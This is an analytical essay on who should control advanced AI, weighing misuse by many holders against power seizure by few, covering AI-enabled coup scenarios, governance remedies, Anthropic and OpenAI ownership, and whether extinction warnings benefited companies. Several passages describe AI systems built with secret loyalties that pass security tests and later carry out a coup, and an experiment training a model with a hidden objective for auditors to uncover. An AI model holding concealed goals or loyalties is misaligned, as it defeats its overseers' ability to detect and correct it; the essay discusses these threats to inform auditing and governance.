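Someone who can run a model without its safeguards counts as a holder of the dangerous ability, but a customer of a chatbot that refuses to discuss weapons does not. Anthropic uses a separate program to detect and block answers about biological weapons, which Amodei says adds close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models. A company can therefore serve millions of people without giving them the means to cause a pandemic. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer impose such a filter. The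 calculation is a good reason not to publish the weights of a model that would substantially help someone cause a pandemic, but a poor reason to restrict most other uses of AI.

### The danger from the few

Each additional holder of AI adds a risk of misuse, so one holder would be safer than several if misuse were the only danger. But a lone holder would have no equal to stop it from using AI to take power. The table includes both dangers, using invented numbers for a single decade. Each holder has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse. The chance that any holder seizes power is 10% divided by the number of holders, because they check each other.

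| Holders | Chance that someone causes a catastrophe | Chance that someone seizes power | Chance of at least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.01% | 63.2% |

When these chances are small, the safest number of holders is roughly √(A/p), where A is the chance that a lone holder seizes power and p is the chance that any given holder causes a catastrophe. In this example, that is √(0.1/0.001), or 10. If each holder were ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the safest number would fall to about 3. A single holder is safest only if A is less than about twice p. That would require trusting one holder with complete power almost as much as any of its rivals with a share of it.

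The numbers could easily be wrong, and so could the assumption that holders check each other. Ten companies might collude, or one might get so far ahead that the other nine could hardly check it. But anyone who argues that the danger justifies having a single holder has to claim that A is very small, and the usual argument omits A.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) why it might not be small. People who seize power have always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. Bostrom mentions that during the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point had all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. They still lost, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this obstacle:

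- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
- Someone who runs an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- A few insiders could have exclusive use of AI that is better than any human at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons, and could quietly build up power with it.

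All three are easier when few people control the best AI. Military robots with a secret loyalty are much more dangerous if the whole army buys from one supplier. The secrecy that would keep a dangerous model away from terrorists also makes exclusive use more likely. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about what AI might soon be able to do. The same is true of a pandemic made with AI's help, so people who take that danger seriously can't consistently dismiss the risk of a coup as speculation.

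In one paper, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous AI models and warn that someone could use AI for censorship and mass surveillance to concentrate power irreversibly. They count a permanent dystopia, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. On that view, a restriction that prevents a pandemic but makes a permanent dictatorship much more likely does not necessarily make the world safer.

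Amodei thinks people should probably worry more about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize power than about misuse by individuals. He is most afraid of the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for the chief executive of one. He argues that these companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but that a company could use its products to brainwash its many customers.

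### From "few" to "us"

OpenAI's founders debated whether to restrict access to their work within weeks of announcing the organisation in December 2015. On 2 January 2016, in emails published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Demis Hassabis warned Elon Musk that making AI open source might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever partly agreed. He argued that if AI suddenly began improving very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He thought OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied, "Yup."

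OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange to show that Musk had known about the plan. The email is also some evidence that the safety argument was sincere, because Sutskever thought openness was the better policy for recruitment in the short term. But the person he feared needed an enormous amount of hardware, which in 2016 only a government or a company like Google had. His argument is therefore a reason to keep secrets from one or two rich rivals, but it gives little reason to keep them from ordinary researchers, who could not have afforded the machines.

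Hassabis led one of those rich rivals. He and OpenAI's founders could agree that openness was dangerous and still disagree about who should have the technology. Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

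By September 2017, the founders were making the same accusation against each other. Musk wanted initial control of a new for-profit company, though he expected his influence over the board to fall to about 25% as it grew. Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to his terms in an email that OpenAI (2024) has published. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

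Their reply identifies the gap in the argument. Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever could each have said that AI was too dangerous for everyone to have, but even if they were right, that would not have shown which of them to trust. Anyone who wants to be one of the few who control AI needs separate evidence that they are less likely than others to abuse the power, that someone can remove them if they do, and that their successors will be as careful.

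People who build a technology often overlook who will control it after them. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and they kept working after Germany's defeat. Most later wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then, Bostrom writes, they no longer controlled nuclear policy. An AI company could lose control of its technology in the same way. The Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic in February 2026 suggests that a government may not accept a company's limits on how the government uses its AI.

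Amodei has offered a better defence of "us" by arguing for democracies instead of his own company. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. It would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Voters can remove a democratic government and courts can restrain it, whereas most of the world has no such checks on an AI company.

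But those safeguards mainly protect a democracy's own citizens. A person in Kenya or Indonesia cannot vote in an American election, and would have little protection if the coalition abused its military superiority. Amodei also warns in his 2026 essay that AI could let democratic governments get around the safeguards at home, because it takes so few people to operate. He compares AI in democratic hands to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI only "within limits".

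The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objects to this strategy, which Amodei calls an "entente". In an October 2024 essay he argued, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that it doesn't matter who wins a race to superintelligence if nobody can control it, so the coalition's democratic values would offer no protection.

Others would have a single project develop advanced AI. In July 2017 Brockman listed three stages for OpenAI: a non-profit, a for-profit company, and a "Government project", with question marks for the date. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

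A single project would end commercial racing among its members and might guard its secrets better, but it is also very close to the first row of the table. Hadshar and Davidson argued against a single Western project in a 2024 article, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They were also unsure whether it would slow the race, since China might speed up in response. An international project would at least have members who distrusted each other, but one country could still dominate it if most of the chips and researchers were on its territory.

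In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on fast.ai the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) attacked the idea that the statement's signers should be in charge. They argued that the greatest dangers of technology have come from people who use it to gather wealth and power, and that industry leaders had proposed rules that would strengthen their own position. They compared these leaders to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

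They don't deny that a small group could do great harm with AI. They think a "rogue human" with AI's help is a much likelier and earlier threat than a rogue machine, which is a reason for some restrictions, but they object to who would benefit from them. They also say that if industry leaders really thought current or upcoming systems could kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. That would test the leaders' sincerity, but it would also give the technology to the people who already control the police and the army. They ask a more useful question when they ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems built at all, since the argument for limiting control to a few depends on the assumption that somebody must have them.

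### Remedies for both dangers

A remedy for misuse of AI can make abuse of power easier, and vice versa. Computing power, for example, is easier to control than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that large data centres are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, officials can measure how much computing a company uses, and a handful of firms dominate several steps of chipmaking. But whoever controls those firms could use the same advantages to favour allies and cut off opponents. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, list the centralisation of power among the risks. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls regularly and building in legal safeguards.

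One option is to require several parties to approve a risky training run. Suppose three independent bodies vote, and each has a 10% chance of giving in to someone who wants to abuse the system and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe project.

| Rule | Chance that an abuser gets approval | Chance that a safe project fails |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
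| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two votes out of three reduces both errors. Requiring all three, as in Vitalik Buterin's proposed switch, is much safer against abuse but lets any one body stop everything. These figures depend on the bodies being independent, and three agencies whose heads all answer to one president would be little better than one agency.

Outside auditors can help with both dangers if they have enough access. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A secret loyalty to a company's chief executive would probably be more difficult to find, because people would try harder to hide it. Still, the experiment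 is a good argument for giving auditors the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do. Auditors cannot stop a release or a coup by themselves, so someone with legal authority has to act on what they find.

That authority would normally be a government agency, which can restrain companies but is much less able to restrain the government it belongs to. Public oversight therefore has to include legislators and courts that can inspect the state's own AI. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that developers share their most powerful systems with more than one institution. Limiting any one holder's power in these ways would make a coup harder but would do little to stop terrorists. Each additional institution is also another place from which someone could steal a model.

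A general halt on training more advanced models would avoid the choice of whether many people or few should control them, but people would keep the models they already have, and somebody would have to enforce the halt. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as training methods improved. A training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's law, takes roughly 69 million hours on a common AI chip. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, ten years later the same result would take about 68,000 hours, or fewer than 100 chips running for a month. Inspectors can easily find a giant data centre, but finding 100 chips would require something closer to the surveillance Bostrom describes. A halt is therefore most useful for gaining time to do safety research and build institutions.

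| Remedy | Protection against misuse by one of many | Protection against abuse by the few | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | Good, if officials can block dangerous models | Good against companies, poor against the government itself | Depends on independent courts and legislators |
| Outside auditors | Some, if others act on their findings | Some, especially against secret loyalties | Auditors have no power to enforce |
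| General halt | Good for models not yet built | Good for models not yet built | Enforcement gets more intrusive as training gets cheaper |
| Limits on any one holder | Little | Good, while holders stay independent | More places from which to steal a model |

Several of these remedies would work better together. A small number of separate companies could hold the most capable models and filter what their customers can do with them, while auditors examined the companies and a regulator answered to courts and legislators. This would protect against terrorists without relying on any one company to behave well. But it would fail if the companies merged or acted as one, which is another reason to keep any antitrust waiver narrow.

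## Whether the warnings brought the companies money and control

A handful of companies hold the most capable AI models, and their owners have become extraordinarily rich. Some critics think that talk of catastrophe helped bring this about. The wealth is easy to document, but estimating how much of it the companies would have had if they had kept quiet about the danger is much harder.

### Who owns and controls Anthropic and OpenAI

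Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. The sale raised about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At $83 a share, the shares in existence were worth about $1.1 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, values the company at $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. The price had risen by then, but the higher figure also seems to include shares that employees and others have yet to receive.

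Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, took Amazon's and Google's percentages from the prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives the founders' percentage and the values.

| Holder | Share of the company | Value at $83 a share | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $160.7 billion | None |
| Google | 13.4% | $147.3 billion | None |
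| The seven founders | 12.6% | $138.9 billion | At least 50.1% |

The founders' votes come from a single special share, which carries no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they keep this share however many ordinary shares they give away, and that it disappears if their holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. If they all do so, each will still have about $4 billion. Together they will own about 2.5% of Anthropic but control as much of the general vote through the special share as before.

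Only three of Anthropic's seven directors are elected by general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four. Its members, who include Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve, are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they appoint their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but not to AI safety, and says that the founders and employees together could overrule it. The trust is therefore a check on the founders if they lose their staff's support, but only a weak one otherwise.

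OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The non-profit would get anything above that. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a company worth $500 billion, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's board. Sam Altman received no shares, so his main gain from OpenAI has been influence.

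Seven people control Anthropic, but the company depends heavily on a few much larger ones. Its largest shareholders, Amazon and Google, have no votes, but they have other kinds of power because they rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Zinner says that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing, and that its suppliers' contracts specify when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. He found no evidence that a supplier had used these rights to put pressure on the company.

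### Where fear did bring in money

Fear of AI clearly helped fund these companies at the start. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent years funding research on extinction risks, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million the next year. Elon Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars partly because he feared what Google might build. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and they would have been much harder to recruit for a company that dismissed their worries.

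The two rounds together come to less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in November 2026, but without them there would have been no company to invest in later. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried both belonged to circles that had worried about AI for years, so they don't fit the usual picture of investors taken in by hype. The founders shared that worry and told people who already had it that Anthropic would build AI more carefully.

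Later investors had more ordinary reasons. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a month after its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, explained the idea to his bosses in an email that was later made public in the American government's antitrust case against Google. He had looked at how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models and become "very, very worried", and OpenAI offered a way to catch up. A critic might instead link the investment to OpenAI's announcement that February that it would not yet release the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. That decision made headlines around the world, but Scott's worry was Google's lead.

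OpenAI also said it restructured because it needed capital, since training and running models is so expensive. This expense also explains Amazon's and Google's large stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic needed their chips and data centres, and they wanted Anthropic as a customer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, yet Amazon's stake is worth more than the combined stakes of Anthropic's seven founders.

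By 2026 Anthropic had sales to show investors. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. At that rate it would take in about $67 billion a year, and the offer price valued it at roughly 16 times that amount. That is expensive, but investors often pay such prices for companies that grow this fast, whether or not they warn of catastrophe.

### Companies that warn and companies that don't

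Nvidia has done better than any company that warns of extinction. It was worth $5.08 trillion on 14 September 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, owns about 3.5% of it, so his stake was worth nearly $180 billion, more than the combined stakes of Anthropic's founders. Mark Zuckerberg, who called doomsday talk irresponsible, is worth about $200 billion. These two cases show that people can get rich from technology without warning of catastrophe. But Nvidia makes its money from chips and Meta from advertising, so the cases don't show that warnings are useless to a company that sells models.

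Mistral's business is closer to Anthropic's, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, regards talk of AGI as a kind of religion. In September 2025 investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. But Anthropic was two years older and had much more computing power and annualised revenue of more than $5 billion. Any of these could explain the gap even if the warnings had no effect.

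The fairest comparison may be between two companies that had nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build only a safe superintelligence. In September 2024 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of extinction are absurd, left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Both men are among the most famous researchers in the field, and investors seem to have paid mainly for that. A single comparison isn't conclusive, particularly as the market changed a great deal in those 18 months, but one would expect a bigger difference if warning of catastrophe greatly helped a startup raise money.

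Founders can also keep control without mentioning catastrophe. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes but owns a much smaller share of the company. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41% of the companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually leaves the founders with most of the votes. Anthropic does give the danger as a reason for its own structure, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. This supports the claim that AI builders use the risk to justify their position. It is less clear that they needed to, since investors accept founder control at companies that don't cite such a risk.

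Warning about AI risk hasn't reliably brought companies political influence either. Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg both attended President Trump's meeting with AI executives at the White House on 29 September 2026. 罗 (2026) reports in *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”* that Vice President Vance had suggested two weeks earlier that companies asking for regulation might be offering a Trojan horse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a divided appeals court panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September, although a lower court had mostly sided with the company in August. Warnings may have won Altman a respectful hearing in the Senate in 2023, but under the Trump administration they have probably reduced Anthropic's influence more than they have increased it.

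### How share prices reacted to the call to slow down

Many critics see alarm about AI as a form of advertising. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that telling people a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power" and therefore its market value. Luccioni and LaCroix add that frightened protesters unintentionally help the companies too, by treating AI as a single, nearly unstoppable thing. Their point about the public's muddled idea of "AI" is good. But if executives' warnings and activists' protests both raise a company's value, almost any strong reaction to AI would seem to confirm the theory, so it needs a test it could fail.

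Amodei's essay calling for slower development appeared on Saturday, 12 September 2026. When the American stock market opened on Monday, chipmakers' shares fell sharply. The table gives closing figures, except for the four large technology companies, whose figures are from Monday morning.

| Shares | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | −5.86% |
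| Nvidia | −3.36% |
| SoftBank (Japanese investor in OpenAI) | about −10.7% |
| Amazon | about −1.6% |
| Meta | about +1.4% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | almost +2% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +13.85% |
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −0.48% |

金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026) reported that every company in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell and that it was the index's worst day since 1 July. Nvidia lost about $177 billion in market value.

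Some of the fall had other causes. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, notes that oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, government borrowing costs had touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Economists usually separate the effect of an event from the general mood with a simple formula:

unusual change = actual change − β × change in the whole market,

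where β is how much a share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. If chip shares typically move twice as much as the market, the market's fall of 0.48% accounts for about one percentage point, and the remaining 4.9 points are unusual. This correction is incomplete, since high interest rates hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future more than they hurt the average company.

Nvidia's shares had also been falling before the essay appeared. 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026) reports that they fell 8.32% in total over the five trading days after 4 September. Since 14 September was the fifth of those days, the shares must have lost about 5% in the first four, more than they lost after the essay. In that earlier week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about extinction, so fear of AI may also have contributed to that decline.

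Chip shares fell, but on 18 September 董 judged that the call to slow down AI had not made them collapse, and that investors seemed to care only about orders. This doesn't mean that the index had regained everything it lost on the Monday. 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reports that analysts at Bernstein had already told investors not to worry too much, because slowing down is not stopping and most demand for chips now comes from running existing models.

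The pattern makes sense if investors were thinking about who spends money on AI and who receives it. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Roytburg that in a slowdown Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and collect returns on the ones they had, while Nvidia would lose orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that Meta and other developers could use the extra time to catch up. Neither treated the essay as an advertisement for AI. The companies that gained most sell protection, and CrowdStrike's rise suggests that fear can be very good for business, in this case the business of defending computers against AI.

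The episode is evidence against the simplest advertising theory, in which any frightening statement by an important executive raises the value of the whole industry, but it doesn't refute a narrower one. Amodei's essay both warned about AI and proposed developing it more slowly, and the proposal could have hurt chipmakers even if the warning impressed everybody. A company could also gain customers from warnings that hurt its suppliers.

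Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that critics most often accuse of profiting from fear, were not publicly traded that day, and their investors' share prices are a poor substitute. SoftBank owned a large stake in OpenAI, but it also owned most of Arm, a chip designer whose shares fell by 9.74%. Shares in Microsoft and Google rose, but their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, though big, were small compared with the rest of their businesses. Nobody can tell from these prices whether investors' opinion of Anthropic rose or fell between Friday and Monday.

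Share prices can also mislead when a warning coincides with a boom. Nvidia's value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. But the shares had already jumped 24% five days earlier, after Nvidia forecast far higher sales than expected.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A prospectus is meant to sell shares, so it is a good place to look for advertising. Anthropic's says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page document and wrote that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's "main selling point". She also noted that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety.

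However, American law requires companies to list the risks that matter to investors, and shareholders can sue over important omissions. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of disaster at up to 25%, so the company could hardly leave that risk out. The length of its risk section also proves little about whether it uses warnings of catastrophe to attract investors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. But the risk section in the filing by Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, runs to 50,400 words, and nobody accuses Quantinuum of doing that.

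The document's tone is more revealing. Mowshowitz read it closely and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The document mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as ordinary engineering, and says little about the costs the company might accept for safety. If Anthropic's leaders believed fear attracted money, they had good reason to emphasise the danger to people deciding whether to hand over $93.5 billion.

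The advertising theory is partly right. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei gave that same development as his first reason for wanting to slow down. A truthful description of this ability will therefore sound like a warning to the public and a sales pitch to investors, but this alone doesn't show that Anthropic issues the warnings in order to sell.

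The prospectus itself warns of the outcome that critics fear, stating that AI "has the potential to concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries, and that this could harm society. Investors bought the shares anyway. Disclosing a danger to shareholders protects the company from lawsuits without reducing the danger.

### The claim that warnings distract from present harms

Warnings could also help AI companies by keeping attention away from what their products do now. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published two days after Amodei's essay, Lennard (2026) argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid facing the known harms of AI, such as its use in war and the damage done by data centres. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms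 was growing across the political spectrum.

Kayser-Bril, of AlgorithmWatch, thinks Musk had used this kind of distraction before. In his account, Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system of capsules in tubes, in 2013 to derail California's plan for a high-speed railway, and it worked. But California began building the railway in 2015, so the distraction was at best a partial success. Kayser-Bril also finds it remarkable that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe while AI executives emphasise it. The nuclear industry had good reason to play it down, because after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators approved no new reactors for construction until 2012. Fear of catastrophe brought that industry more scrutiny, so talking about extinction would be a risky way for AI companies to avoid it.

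Lennard's evidence about timing supports her account of why executives gave the warnings but weakens her account of their effect. If the warnings were meant to stop people noticing data centres, they failed badly. By September 2026 executives had been talking about extinction for more than three years, and opposition to data centres was stronger than ever. Luccioni and LaCroix, who also think the warnings are a distraction, report that polls found most Americans against building more data centres, and that New York State, Thailand and several cities had temporarily halted construction.

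Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe the claim as a causal chain. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns both public debate and lawmaking towards the future. These effects are said to draw attention away from present harms. Each link needs evidence of causation, but the critics mostly show that the events happened at the same time.

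Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and thought it simpler to explain both the investment and the fear as results of ChatGPT. They added that more investment wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms, since some of the money could go towards fixing them. Risto Uuk, a co-author, has an interest in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the argument is easy to check and seems right.

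#### What experiments and news coverage show

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim directly in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in all, and published their analysis plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them.

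Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about extinction makes people worry less about discrimination.

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. When researchers compare two groups of n people each, the smallest difference they can usually detect is about

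2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary. With 1,000 people in each group, that is about an eighth of a standard deviation. A smaller fall in concern could easily escape notice, but it would also be a rather feeble distraction.

Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund examined 5,846 English-language articles from the six months before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found that coverage of AI rose tenfold after the release, and that articles increasingly connected AI with danger. If present harms had made up 40% of the coverage before the release and only 20% afterwards, they would still have received five times as much coverage. Present harms can therefore receive much more scrutiny even as their share of coverage falls, though critics could reply that coverage of them would have grown even faster without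 the talk of extinction.

Executives also dominated coverage of AI before extinction became a popular subject. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 British articles about AI from 2018. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products and announcements, and a third of the sources worked in industry, almost twice as many as worked in universities. Journalists were clearly turning to technology companies without the warnings, though the warnings may still have made a difference later.

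In a 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald looked for signs that attention to extinction risk had hurt people who work on present harms. He found no sign of a decline in internet searches, prominent campaigners' social media followings, or the money their organisations raised. These measures are crude and covered only the first year of the boom.

#### Why legislators could still be distracted

This doesn't settle what legislators do, because Hoes and Gilardi measured how people felt shortly after reading a few headlines. A legislator can worry equally about two problems and still have time to write a law about only one, since committee hearings, expert staff and days before an election are limited even if concern is not. Legislators also meet lobbyists, who can come back every month and offer a draft bill. Even if every voter remained worried about discrimination, a company might persuade a committee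 to spend the year on superintelligence.

A better test would be how legislators spent their time. In the autumn of 2023, when talk of extinction was at a high point, Senator Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI for his colleagues. One was about doomsday scenarios, and others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and the use of AI in areas such as health care. Critics complained, reasonably, that too many chief executives attended, but the agenda left plenty of room for present harms. In April 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes, but by November 2026 it had passed no law on catastrophic risk.

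The forums are only one example, and a topic's place on an agenda doesn't show how seriously anyone took it. Someone trying to prove the distraction claim could compare what the same committees worked on before and after executives began their warnings, and look for bills on present harms that sponsors dropped to make room for work on catastrophic risk. Officials' diaries and companies' lobbying papers would be better evidence. If they showed that a company warned about extinction in public and asked legislators in private to delay a bill on discrimination for that reason, they would supply the missing link between the warnings and delayed action on present harms.
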